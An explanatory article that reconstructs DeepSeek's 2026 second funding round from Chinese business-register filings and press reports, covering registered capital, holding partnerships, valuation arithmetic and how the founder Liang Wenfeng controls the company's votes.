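# How DeepSeek's November 2026 business registry change revealed its second funding round

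## What China's company register shows about a private funding round

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of artificial intelligence models founded by Liang Wenfeng. Its operating company is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. The company was established in July 2023, and its legal representative, the person who acts in its name, is Pei Tian, according to Eastmoney's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal. The company's registered capital, a nominal sum in the company register, rose in November 2026. Outsiders can infer much about DeepSeek's second funding round from the entries behind that rise.

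Outsiders have to infer the round from the register because the operating company is a limited liability company. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, requires such a company to send its financial report to each shareholder. Only a joint stock company that has issued shares to the public must publish its report. Only shareholders have the right to copy the minutes of meetings and the articles of association, which are the company's constitution. The law doesn't require a private company to announce that it has raised money, but the company must keep its register entry current, and a round that brings in new owners changes that entry.

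### Registered capital and the premium

Article 47 of the Company Law defines a limited liability company's registered capital as the total contributions that all its shareholders have subscribed for, meaning committed to pay. Paid-in capital is the part they have actually paid, and the two figures can differ for years. Under Article 4, a shareholder is liable up to the subscribed amount, whether or not they have paid it. One English translation of Article 4 mistakenly says "contributions they have made", but the Chinese text, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国公司法* (2023), refers to the subscribed contribution.

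China has loosened and then tightened the deadline for shareholders to pay in their capital. *聚焦 2023 年《公司法》中有限责任公司资本制度变革* (Zhou, Liao and Zhang, 2024), a client briefing from the law firm Han Kun, compares the versions of the law. The 1993 law required shareholders to pay everything at once. The 2005 revision gave them two years, or five in an investment company, and the 2013 revision removed the deadline. The current law requires payment within five years of the company's founding.

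When a company adds capital later, the five years run from the date the increase is registered, under the company registration measures of the State Administration for Market Regulation, the national market regulator (国家市场监督管理总局, *公司登记管理实施办法*, 2024). Capital registered in November 2026 could therefore stay unpaid until November 2031, if the articles of association allow it. Companies registered before July 2024, including the operating company, have until 30 June 2027 to shorten any payment schedule that would run more than five years past that date. A limited liability company does not need an auditor's certificate that the capital has come in, and shareholders may contribute patents, land-use rights, equity in other firms or data instead of cash. A new capital figure in the register therefore shows that shareholders have committed to contribute, but does not show that they have transferred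 any money.

Registered capital roughly determines how a company is divided among its shareholders. Votes are proportional to contributions unless the articles of association provide otherwise, and profits are proportional to paid-up contributions unless all the shareholders agree on another split. The total amount matters much less. Two founders who contribute equally each own half of the company, whether they put in 50 yuan each or 5 million.

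An investor who joins after the company has grown in value will normally pay far more than the nominal amount of its new registered capital. The Company Law assigns the excess, called the premium, to the capital reserve, which is part of owners' equity on the balance sheet, though Article 213 refers only to premiums on share issues. Guidance from the Ministry of Finance (财政部), *《企业会计准则第 37号——金融工具列报》应用指南* (2006), also covers companies without shares. The company deducts transaction costs and divides the rest of what it receives between paid-in capital and capital reserve, where the excess is called "capital premium". The company's accounts therefore record the premium, but only shareholders receive them.

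### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 100 yuan of registered capital and issues 25 yuan more to a new investor, who pays 1,000 yuan for it.

The total is now 125 yuan, so the investor holds 25/125, or 20%. (The new capital is a quarter of the old, but the investor's stake is measured against the enlarged total.) If 1,000 yuan buys a fifth of the company, the whole company is worth 5,000 yuan at that price. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new money. Subtracting the 1,000 yuan gives the pre-money valuation of 4,000 yuan, which is what the investor and the old owners agreed the company was worth before the deal. The investor paid 40 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. In the accounts, 25 yuan goes to paid-in capital and 975 yuan to the capital reserve.

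The register shows only that registered capital rose from 100 yuan to 125 and who the new shareholder is. Anyone can calculate the 20% stake from this, but not the price the investor paid. The entry would look the same if the investor had paid 25 yuan, for a post-money valuation of 125 yuan, or a million yuan, for a valuation of 5 million.

In general terms, let *R* be the old registered capital, *r* the new registered capital and *P* the money paid for it. Then:

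- the investor's share is *r* / (*R* + *r*)
- the post-money valuation is *P* × (*R* + *r*) / *r*
- the pre-money valuation is *P* × *R* / *r*

*R* and *r* are public, but *P* is not. A single price from another source is enough to calculate it. Suppose one investor discloses that it paid 200 yuan for 5 of the 25. That is 40 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, and the other figures follow by multiplication if every investor paid the same price.

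A rise in registered capital together with a new shareholder's name points to fresh investment. Either change alone can have another cause. If an existing shareholder sells a fifth of the company to a newcomer, a new name appears, but the registered capital stays at 100 and the money goes to the seller. If a company converts part of its reserves into registered capital, the total rises although no money has come in, and ordinarily the owners and their shares stay the same. The two changes together also imply consent inside the company, because shareholders with at least two thirds of the votes must approve an increase, and the existing owners, who have the first right to subscribe for it, must have waived that right or declined to use it.

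### Why investors gather in a limited partnership

The new name on the shareholder list may belong to a holding partnership rather than an investor. When a round has many participants, they often invest through one of these, a limited partnership set up to hold shares in one company on behalf of all of them. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2006) governs limited partnerships, which its official English version calls "limited liability partnerships".

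Such a partnership has at least one general partner, who runs it and has unlimited liability for its debts. The limited partners supply money and can lose no more than they subscribed. They may not manage the partnership or represent it to outsiders, but they have the right to see its audited accounts and to sue if the general partner neglects its duties. Listed companies and state-owned enterprises may not become general partners, so a listed company can invest this way only as a limited partner.

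One reason to use a limited partnership is that it lets more people invest in a company. A limited liability company may have no more than 50 shareholders, and a limited partnership no more than 50 partners. The partnership counts as one shareholder and, if it has a single general partner, has room for 49 other investors. The general partner also controls the partnership's votes in the company, because it manages the partnership's affairs, however little of the money is its own. If a limited partner later sells its entire interest, only the partnership's record changes, not the company's.

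A partnership has its own register entry, which is usually more informative to outsiders than the company's. The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Registration of Market Entities* (2021) require a partnership to register the names and domiciles of all partners, each partner's form of liability, the total contribution and the name of the executive partner. The Law on Partnerships also requires the amount each limited partner has subscribed. In the invented example, suppose that a partnership holds the 25 yuan and that one limited partner accounts for 5 of them. That partner has 20% of the partnership, which has 20% of the company, so the partner indirectly holds 4% of the company.

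This last step is uncertain because partners may divide profits however their agreement provides, which need not match the proportions in the register. An indirect stake calculated from the register is therefore best treated as a share of the nominal capital. It equals a share of the proceeds only if the agreement divides profits in the same ratio. The agreement also sets the date by which each partner must pay.

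### The official system and the services that copy it

Anyone can look up a company or partnership on the register's public website, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. The State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)* (2024) make the market regulator responsible for building the system. The registration authority publishes what it has registered or filed, including the company's name, registered capital, legal representative and shareholders. The company enters how much each shareholder has subscribed and paid, when and in what form, and any change in their stakes. Both must do so within 20 working days.

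The company, not the authority, is responsible for the accuracy of what it enters. The paid-in figure is easy to misread because it measures payment against the nominal contribution. In the example, a fully paid entry would be 25 yuan, not 1,000.

Officials check that an application's papers are complete and in the legal form, but they do not look into its substance. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Registration for Changes of Partnerships (Within Authority of Prefectural-Level Cities)* (2025), which cites the national regulations, describes this as a "format review." If the papers pass, the office registers the change on the spot or within three working days, with three more for complicated cases.

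Few people who follow Chinese companies use only the official site. Qichacha and Tianyancha are commercial services that copy its entries, combine them with other public records and link them by name. If a company's shareholders include a partnership, the services link to that partnership's entry, which a reader of the official site would have to search for separately. They also chart the chain of ownership, keep a history of changes and calculate indirect stakes.

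They also supply news sites with material. On 19 November 2026 the technology site DoNews published a brief item on the operating company, *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. It opens by citing the Tianyancha app and ends with a notice that the text is a reprint from Tianyancha and that DoNews does not vouch for its truth. The item combines the operating company's record with that of its new shareholder. Combining them is the useful part of the service, since no single page of the register does so.

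### Missing terms and late entries

A company does not have to register or publish the price of an investment or the investment agreement. For registering a change, the Company Law lists a signed application, the resolution behind the change and, where necessary, the amended articles, but not the contract with the investors. Such contracts commonly include terms that matter as much as the price, such as a right to sell the stake back, a veto over certain decisions or a prior claim on the assets if the company fails. Side agreements between individual investors and the founder may change the terms further. Two investors with identical entries in the register can therefore hold quite different rights. Outsiders also cannot be sure how votes are divided, since the articles may depart from the rule that votes follow contributions.

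A wider exception also covers disclosures that touch on state secrets, national security or the public interest. Under State Council rules, they need approval from the authorities in charge of those matters.

A change in a partnership can take a little over seven weeks to become public, even if every deadline is met. The managing partner has 15 days from the decision to apply for registration, the office may take up to six working days to process the application, and publication may take up to 20 more working days. The company in which the partnership invests files separately, so new partners may appear in the partnership's record before the partnership appears in the company's, or the other way round. Data services add further delay because they refresh their copies on their own schedules. The DoNews item dates both of its changes only to "recent days", so a reader who needs the registration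 date has to check the registry entry.

Errors can enter at any of these points. A company may file a wrong figure that a format review will not catch, and a data service may copy an entry before it is complete or link two firms with similar names. More often, perhaps, people misread a correct entry. The August 2026 Eastmoney item had a headline about a 15-fold capital increase in three years. The registered capital had risen from 1 million yuan to about 16.4 million, but this is nominal capital, and its growth has no fixed relation to the money raised or to the growth in the company's value. The same item lists 4 employees with social insurance in 2023 and 46 in 2025. Those figures count only people insured through one legal entity, and a business that employs staff through affiliated companies will have more.

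## What was reported before the filing, and how the filing came to light

Journalists had been following the round since July, and the November filing confirmed it and added details. By the end of October, they had reported its approximate size, a valuation and the names of most of the large investors. DeepSeek had announced none of this. The information came from unnamed people who knew about the deal, and many of the Chinese articles summarised reports by foreign news organisations.

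### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

DeepSeek completed its first funding round, of about 51 billion yuan, in June 2026 and was seeking more money within weeks. On 14 July, the US technology news site The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million* (2026) that DeepSeek wanted to raise 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and was considering a Shanghai stock listing in 2027. About an hour later, the South China Morning Post reported a valuation of $70 billion in Jiang's *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (2026).

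On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had told prospective investors it was pausing the talks (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). The talks had resumed by 7 August, when the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *DeepSeek重启融资，三年市值对齐腾讯？* (2026). According to that article, DeepSeek was now seeking nearly $8 billion at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, about $74 billion, and had paused because someone leaked an internal speech by Liang. Bloomberg's headline linked the pause to "viral posts", which is consistent with TMTPost's explanation if the posts were about the speech.

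Most of the TMTPost article was about a different leak, of marketing material for a proposed 300 million yuan fund that would invest in DeepSeek at a valuation of $71 billion. The fund's manager was a small Fuzhou firm that had specialised in medical investments. Investors in the fund would pay 10% up front and a fifth of any profit. TMTPost guessed that a larger fund had secured an allocation and that the Fuzhou firm was reselling part of it. Many people online thought the material was fake because it put DeepSeek's coding ability only 0.3% behind the best model from Anthropic, the US developer of Claude. Cui Tianyi, who leads a product team at DeepSeek, replied publicly that DeepSeek's own paper gave benchmark scores of 80.6 and 80.8, and later corrected the gap to 0.248%. Cui did not confirm anything about the funding round.

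For the next seven weeks the reported size of the round hardly changed. The Information wrote on 25 August that the round was going "full steam ahead". Its article *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* (2026), published on 24 September, still put the round at roughly the original 50 billion yuan. Two people with direct knowledge supplied the revenue figure, which Liang had given to investors at a meeting, so some of the leaks may have started with the investors.

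The amount then doubled in a month. On 8 October it stood at 80 billion yuan or more, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest backers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). By 22 October several news organisations had it at about 100 billion yuan, but they disagreed on whether the deal was done:

- Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was finalising the round, that it should close within days and that the terms could still change.
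- Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had already raised the money, after increasing its target at least twice, from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion.
- The Information described the round as complete.
- Shanghai Securities News, citing one source, wrote of a plan to expand the round to as much as 100 billion.

China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives the first two accounts, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) gives the last. Global Times asked DeepSeek about the reports and got no comment.

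### The report of 30 October

The most detailed leak appeared on 30 October in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* (2026). It opens by citing "details of the round obtained by The Information", without naming who provided them. Chinese sites published summaries the same afternoon. One of the earliest, from the news outlet Caiwen, ran on the finance portal Eastmoney as *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The technology site Zhidx followed 14 minutes later with *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

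They put the total at 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. Tencent had invested 10 billion yuan, the same as in the first round. CATL and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, had together invested 10 billion, up from 5 billion. Monolith, a Beijing venture capital firm, had invested 7.5 billion and Boyu Capital 3.5 billion. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed securities firms had invested between 2 billion and 8 billion each. Several consumer and manufacturing companies, including the phone maker vivo and the food-delivery company Meituan, had invested between 1 billion and 3 billion each.

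The Information's sources also said the target had doubled because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive in China and DeepSeek wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended badly. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) reported that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million, over five times the price in most countries. Other outlets cited heavy investor demand as a reason for the larger target. The explanations are compatible, since DeepSeek could raise more only if investors were willing to provide it.

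The valuation was less clear. An article from the technology site IT Home, *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), reprinted by the finance site JRJ, put it above 615.5 billion yuan, while TMTPost wrote that it had reached that figure. Neither article specified whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, the 105.5 billion yuan of new money would have brought the company's value to 721 billion.

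The summaries also differ on who supplied the money. TMTPost reported that 27% of the second round came from state investors, 26.5% from venture capital and 41.9% from technology companies. Zhidx and Eastmoney apply only the 27% to the second round. They round the technology companies' share to 42% and apply it to both rounds combined, along with a separate figure of 19% for state investors.

The arithmetic supports the second reading. State investors put in 27% of the second round's 105.5 billion yuan, about 28.5 billion, and 2% of the first round's 51 billion, about 1 billion. Their total of 29.5 billion is 19% of the combined 156.5 billion, which matches the figure in Zhidx and Eastmoney. The 26.5% for venture capital probably covers both rounds too. Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round, according to TMTPost's August article, which is 12.8% of the combined total.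 Liang's share, the 19% from state investors, the 26.5% and the 41.9% add up to 100%, allowing for rounding. TMTPost's three figures for the second round alone add up to only 95.4%, with the rest unexplained. However, Zhidx ranked venture capital and private equity third, behind the state, and 26.5% would put them second. Even so, the 41.9% should not be quoted as a share of the second round, and the 26.5% probably should not be either.

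### Two days in November

TMTPost's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026), a brief item taken from the business news service 21财经, reports that the operating company's registry entry changed on 17 November and that the new shareholder, Hangzhou Chengyan, holds a 17.265% stake. The press reported the change within two days, although the rules allow 20 working days for publication.

Yang's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), one of the first reports, appeared in STAR Market Daily, a Shanghai financial news outlet, at 14:13 on 19 November. Its headline says that the "hundred-billion" round has landed. Yang gave the new registered capital, traced the ownership up to Hangzhou Chengyan and listed Chengyan's 31 new partners with their percentages. Half an hour later, National Business Daily published three paragraphs under the same main headline, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). They match Yang's text almost word for word but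 cite the Tianyancha app. DoNews also ran a reprint from Tianyancha that day. These articles may all go back to one copy of the register, so they are weak evidence for one another.

The next day, 20 November, IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) provided a better check by citing a search of the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System itself. The search showed that registered capital had risen from 16.447496 million yuan to 19.918707 million, and the second figure matches Yang's exactly. Yicai Global's English-language article *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), published the same day, used Qichacha.

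| Outlet | Published | Source for the register entries | Source for the money raised | DeepSeek's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR Market Daily (Yang) | 19 Nov, 14:13 | Registration records, no service named | None given for the total | No statement quoted |
| National Business Daily | 19 Nov, 14:43 | Tianyancha | None given | No statement quoted |
| TMTPost, from 21财经 | 19 Nov, 22:23 | Registration records, no service named | Earlier media reports | No statement quoted |
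| Yicai Global | 20 Nov | Qichacha | Earlier reports | Has not disclosed the amount or other details |
| IT Home | 20 Nov, 19:00 | Official register, for the capital increase | Unnamed sources of the Securities Times | No statement quoted |

None of the five reported any confirmation from DeepSeek, but the filing was a kind of confirmation because the company had to apply for the change.

### What was new in the filing

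The leaks had mostly used brand names, while the filing listed the legal entities. Tencent invested through Shanghai Hengxiu Business Management and CATL through three separate funds. The filing also gave each partner's share of Hangzhou Chengyan to four decimal places, where the leaks had given round sums or ranges. The partnership, its stake in the operating company, the date of the change and some of the investors were all new to readers. Yang's list includes the game company NetEase and the chip designer GigaDevice, which neither Eastmoney nor JRJ had mentioned in connection with the second round.

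The October summaries included China's national AI investment fund, with 1 billion yuan, and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but neither is among the 31 partners under its own name. The state fund had been a direct shareholder of the operating company since June, so it did not need to invest through the partnership. CXMT may have invested through another investor's fund. Yang reported that some industrial companies first had to become limited partners in a fund run by an investment firm, which then joined Hangzhou Chengyan.

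Yang's own sources provided details that no business register would contain. Investors from the first round had priority in the second. DeepSeek vetted the people behind each fund and rejected at least one person whom several fund managers had wanted to sign up. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. A state-backed investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Even those who took part received little information about the company.

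Yicai Global pointed out that the filing did not include the amount raised. The "hundred-billion" figure in the headlines came from the October leaks, and some articles made it easy to confuse the leaked figures with those in the filing. TMTPost listed Tencent's contribution as 328.949 million yuan a few lines before giving the size of the round as 105.5 billion. The smaller number is Tencent's registered contribution to the partnership, whereas The Information had reported that Tencent invested 10 billion.

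In November, reports specified that the valuation was post-money. Yicai Global used the term for the 615.5 billion yuan figure directly after describing the rise in registered capital, so a reader could easily assume that both came from the filing. IT Home also called the figure post-money, citing the Securities Times, whose sources put the amount raised at between 100 billion and 105.5 billion yuan. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣* (2026), also written after the registration change, reported a different post-money valuation, 607.8 billion yuan, for the same 105.5 billion raised. It attributed the numbers to market sources and did not mention the higher valuation.

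## The change in DeepSeek's capital, owners and votes

On 17 November 2026, the registered capital of DeepSeek's operating company rose by 3,471,211 yuan, from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan. IT Home found both totals in the official register. *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地* (2026), from the Sichuan news outlet Chuanguan News, gives the same totals from Qichacha and adds the date. The increase is only about $520,000 because registered capital records the nominal amount and excludes the premium investors paid above it. Press estimates of DeepSeek's valuation after the first round ranged from about 320 billion to 350 billion yuan.

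The increase was 21.1% of the old capital, but the new capital makes up a smaller share of the enlarged company:

- 3,471,211 / 16,447,496 = 21.1%, the growth in registered capital
- 3,471,211 / 19,918,707 = 17.43%, the new capital's share of the new total

The old capital makes up the remaining 82.57%, so a shareholder who took none of the new capital kept 82.57% of their earlier percentage. This dilution would have reduced a 10% stake to 8.257%.

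Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership for the second round, has 17.265%. That is 0.16 percentage points less than 17.43%, so another shareholder must have taken a small part of the increase.

### Registered capital since 2023

The company's capital has changed four times since its founding, three of them in 2026.

| Date | Registered capital (yuan) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,000,000 | Founding |
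| August 2023 | 10,000,000 | Ningbo Cheng'en became the investor |
| April 2026 | 15,000,000 | Liang took all 5,000,000 yuan of new capital |
| 14 July 2026 | 16,447,496 | Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund joined |
| 17 November 2026 | 19,918,707 | Hangzhou Chengyan joined |

The starting figure comes from Eastmoney. According to a 2025 profile of DeepSeek that the research company Exovera compiled from translated records, DeepSeek's capital rose to 10 million yuan and Ningbo Cheng'en became a shareholder in August 2023.

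The April 2026 increase came before any outside money. Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that Liang's registered contribution rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million and his direct stake from 1% to 34%. (The article converts 5.1 million yuan to $746 million, a thousand times too much.) The "veto stake" in the headline *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*, from the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, refers to the rule that certain decisions, including changes to the articles of association, need two thirds of the votes, so a shareholder with more than one third can block them alone. Liang's direct stake gave him that power for less than three months, before the first round reduced it to 31.01%. It is now 25.60%, so he needs other shareholders' votes to block such a decision.

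DeepSeek's first funding round took about a month to appear in the business register. DeepSeek completed the round in mid-June, but on 26 June its registered capital was still 15 million yuan and its only shareholders were Ningbo Cheng'en and Liang, according to *DeepSeek公司今年4月增资*, a DoNews item from Tianyancha. Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) dates the register change to 14 July.

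The latest account, DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026), published on 4 December, puts the year's three capital increases at about 9.92 million yuan in total and lists none after November. April's increase was the largest in nominal terms, even though no outside investor took part.

### Shareholders before and after

After the July increase, Ningbo Cheng'en held 60.19% of DeepSeek, Liang 31.01%, Hangzhou Chengli 8.52% and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 0.28% (Ye, 2026, *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*). The fund holds its stake directly, whereas the other first-round investors hold theirs through Hangzhou Chengli.

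The nominal holdings behind these percentages can be calculated. Before July, Ningbo Cheng'en held 66% of the 15 million yuan in capital, or 9.9 million yuan, and Liang held the other 5.1 million. Hangzhou Chengli now holds 7.0364% of 19,918,707 yuan, or about 1,401,560 yuan. Subtracting these three holdings from July's total leaves about 45,940 yuan for the national AI fund.

The table below compares each shareholder's current percentage, from Chuanguan News, with what it would be if that shareholder had taken no new capital in November.

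| Shareholder | Contribution before (yuan) | Share before | Expected share without new capital | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9,900,000 | 60.19% | 49.70% | 49.7020% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 5,100,000 | 31.01% | 25.60% | 25.6041% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 0 | 0% | 0% | 17.2650% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | about 1,401,560 | 8.52% | 7.04% | 7.0364% |
| National AI fund | about 45,940 | 0.28% | 0.23% | 0.3925% |

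The current percentages add up to exactly 100%. Ningbo Cheng'en's and Liang's match their old contributions to four decimal places (9,900,000 / 19,918,707 is 49.7020%, and 5,100,000 / 19,918,707 is 25.6041%), so neither bought or sold any registered capital in November. The check is less strict for Hangzhou Chengli because its contribution in the table was calculated from its current percentage, but multiplying its July share of 8.52% by 0.8257 also gives about 7.04%.

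Chuanguan News correctly reports in its headline that Liang's stake has been diluted, although he still has the same 5.1 million yuan of registered capital as in April. The fall in Ningbo Cheng'en's share matters more for control, because it now has less than half of the company for the first time since it became the investor in 2023.

### Who took the other 32,237 yuan

Hangzhou Chengyan's registered contribution to the operating company is 3,438,974 yuan, according to Zhidx's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The total increase in registered capital was 3,471,211 yuan, which is 32,237 yuan more than that contribution.

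The national AI fund is the obvious candidate, since it is the only old shareholder whose percentage rose. If it had taken no new capital, it would now have 0.23%. It has 0.3925%, or about 78,180 yuan, which is about 32,240 yuan more than the 45,940 it had before. Because the percentages are given to only four decimal places, this difference could be off by roughly 10 yuan either way, so it is consistent with 32,237.

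Hangzhou Chengyan subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of the capital increase and the national AI fund subscribed the remaining 32,237 yuan, according to Qichacha data reported by Chuanguan News. The fund therefore took part in the second round directly, not through that partnership. Many news reports mentioned only Hangzhou Chengyan because the fund was already a shareholder.

Reports of how much the fund invested fit this result. In its October summary of The Information's report, Zhidx wrote that the fund had put 1 billion yuan into each round. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), from the Zhejiang outlet Chao News, puts the first investment at about 980 million yuan. Roughly the same amount of money therefore bought about 45,940 yuan of registered capital in the first round and 32,237 in the second, as expected if the price had risen.

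Hangzhou Chengyan accounts for 99.07% of the new capital. The fund's share is tiny, but it affects any calculation based on the filing. Treating Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.265% as the whole round leaves out the fund, while crediting the partnership with all 3,471,211 yuan slightly overstates its partners' stake.

### How Liang controls the partnerships' votes

Nearly all the new capital belongs to Hangzhou Chengyan, whose money comes from outside investors. Liang controls its votes through Hangzhou Chengce, a company that has almost no money in the partnership. The chain has four steps:

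1. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, so he can decide how it acts.
2. Hangzhou Chengce is the general partner of both Hangzhou Chengyan and Hangzhou Chengli, as Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) points out.
3. As general partner, Hangzhou Chengce casts the votes that each partnership has as a shareholder of the operating company.
4. The two partnerships have 17.27% and 7.04% of the operating company. If votes follow registered capital, Hangzhou Chengce casts 24.30% of them.

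Hangzhou Chengce probably kept its full 5,000 yuan contribution to Hangzhou Chengyan, even though its share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%. That fall, along with Liang's departure from the list of direct partners, could give the impression that he had lost control of the partnership. Before the investors joined, the partnership's total registered contribution was only 6,000 yuan, and 83.33% of that is 5,000 yuan. The total is now 3,438,979,000 yuan, of which 5,000 yuan is 0.000145%, which rounds to the reported share. Another sign that Hangzhou Chengce's contribution didn't change is that subtracting 5,000 yuan from the new total leaves 3,438,974,000 yuan, exactly a thousand times Hangzhou Chengyan's contribution to the operating company.

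For a general partner, 5,000 yuan is enough. (Chao News mistakenly makes Liang the executive partner "of" Hangzhou Chengce. Hangzhou Chengce is a company and has no partners. It is itself the executive partner of Hangzhou Chengyan.)

Liang also votes his own 25.60%. With the 24.30% that Hangzhou Chengce casts, this comes to 49.91%, slightly less than the majority that an ordinary resolution needs. Full control therefore depends on Ningbo Cheng'en's 49.70%. If Liang directs that partnership too, as the press estimates assume, he has 99.61% of the votes, and the national AI fund has the remaining 0.39%.

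On the same assumption, Liang can change the articles or raise more capital without the votes of the two holding partnerships, because his direct stake and Ningbo Cheng'en's add up to 75.31%, more than the required two thirds. Even if the investors gained control of both holding partnerships and sided with the national AI fund, they would have only 24.69% of the votes, too few to block such a decision. Hangzhou Chengce's role makes Liang's control nearly complete, but he would have a secure majority without it. That could change if later rounds brought in enough new capital, since his direct stake and Ningbo Cheng'en's would keep shrinking while the holding partnerships' combined share grew.

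### Press estimates of Liang's share

The percentages that news reports give for Liang measure either his economic share or his share of the votes. His economic share is his direct stake plus his portion of Ningbo Cheng'en's stake. His share of the votes includes the whole stake of every partnership he controls, even where most of the money belongs to other people.

A July article by AI普瑞斯, *DeepSeek准确估值意外曝光* (2026), put Liang's economic share at about 84% and his votes at about 99.71%. In November IT Home put his direct and indirect holdings at about 67.42%. The second round does not fully explain the difference of about 17 percentage points between the two economic figures. The November increase multiplied unchanged holdings by 0.8257, which would have reduced 84% to about 69%, so at least one of the estimates must be out of date or use another method.

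Liang's 67.42% share of the current capital is about 13.43 million yuan. He holds 5.1 million of it directly, so about 8.33 million must be his part of Ningbo Cheng'en's 9.9 million. If his interest in Ningbo Cheng'en has stayed the same, his economic share at each stage was probably as follows.

| Period | Registered capital (yuan) | Direct stake | Through Ningbo Cheng'en | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
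| Before the April 2026 increase | 10,000,000 | 1.00% | 83.29% | 84.29% |
| April to July 2026 | 15,000,000 | 34.00% | 55.53% | 89.53% |
| July to November 2026 | 16,447,496 | 31.01% | 50.64% | 81.65% |
| Since 17 November 2026 | 19,918,707 | 25.60% | 41.82% | 67.42% |

The first total, 84.29%, also appears in earlier reports. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, a column from June, treats it as the sum of Liang's indirect holdings and a direct stake of 34%. A DoNews headline of 29 April pairs 34% with 84.3%, and Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) still gave 84.29% on 24 July. All three probably repeated a figure from before April, when Liang's direct stake was 1%. His total share was above 84.29% in spring and below it by late July. By this reckoning, the second round reduced his share by about 14 points.

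Feng (2026), in *梁文锋带飞同学*, wrote in October that three of Liang's former university classmates, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, together owned about 9.5% of DeepSeek. All three were early executives at High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that Liang co-founded. The 9.5% figure independently supports the reconstruction in the table, where people other than Liang held about 1.57 million yuan through Ningbo Cheng'en, or 9.55% of DeepSeek's capital at that time. Their share is now 7.89%. Because of these holdings, Liang's economic share is below the 75.31% registered to him and Ningbo Cheng'en together.

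The calculation leaves out any interest Liang may have acquired in the first round, in which he reportedly invested 20 billion yuan. His direct contribution did not change in July, so the shareholder list does not show what he received for that money. If he has a stake in Hangzhou Chengli, which holds 7.04%, his economic share exceeds 67.42% by at most that amount.

The estimates of Liang's votes are easier to reproduce. The July article's figure of 99.71% matches, to within 0.01 percentage points, the combined stakes of Ningbo Cheng'en, Liang and Hangzhou Chengli, which are all the shareholders except the national AI fund. The same method now gives 99.61%, because the fund's stake has grown. The June column and Huxiu both wrote that Liang had 100% of the votes, but they also reported that the fund had voting rights. Liang could have had all the votes only before the fund became a shareholder.

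### Voting rights, board seats and the lock-up

Both articles also report that outside investors in the first round, other than the national AI fund, received only a financial return, with no votes or board seats. These investors also had to accept a five-year lock-up, during which they could not freely sell. Huxiu warned that nobody had officially confirmed the terms and that its sources disagreed about amounts, investors and stakes.

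The register largely supports the report about votes. Investors in Hangzhou Chengli are partners in that partnership, not shareholders of the operating company, so they have no vote at the company's shareholder meetings. The national AI fund is a direct shareholder and has votes unless the articles of association remove them. The ownership structure alone would therefore produce the exception that the press reported for the fund.

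The extent of the fund's rights is less clear. Huxiu describes them as a channel for voting on matters related to computing power. An ordinary shareholder can vote on everything, so restricting the fund to those matters would require a clause in the articles of association or in an agreement. The fund could also have negotiated a veto over certain decisions, which would matter far more than 0.39% of the votes. Neither arrangement would change the percentages in the register.

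The second round again separated money from votes, as Chao News states directly. TMTPost reports that the investors again became limited partners in a holding partnership, and the filing confirms this structure, with Hangzhou Chengce as general partner. Yang reported that DeepSeek generally refused to negotiate, which suggests that it offered largely standard terms.

It is not known whether those terms include another five-year lock-up. Chao News does not mention one. TMTPost writes that the round continues the first round's arrangement, but the rest of its sentence is about the investors' position as limited partners. It is reasonable to guess that the first round's lock-up also applies to the second, but neither report confirms it.

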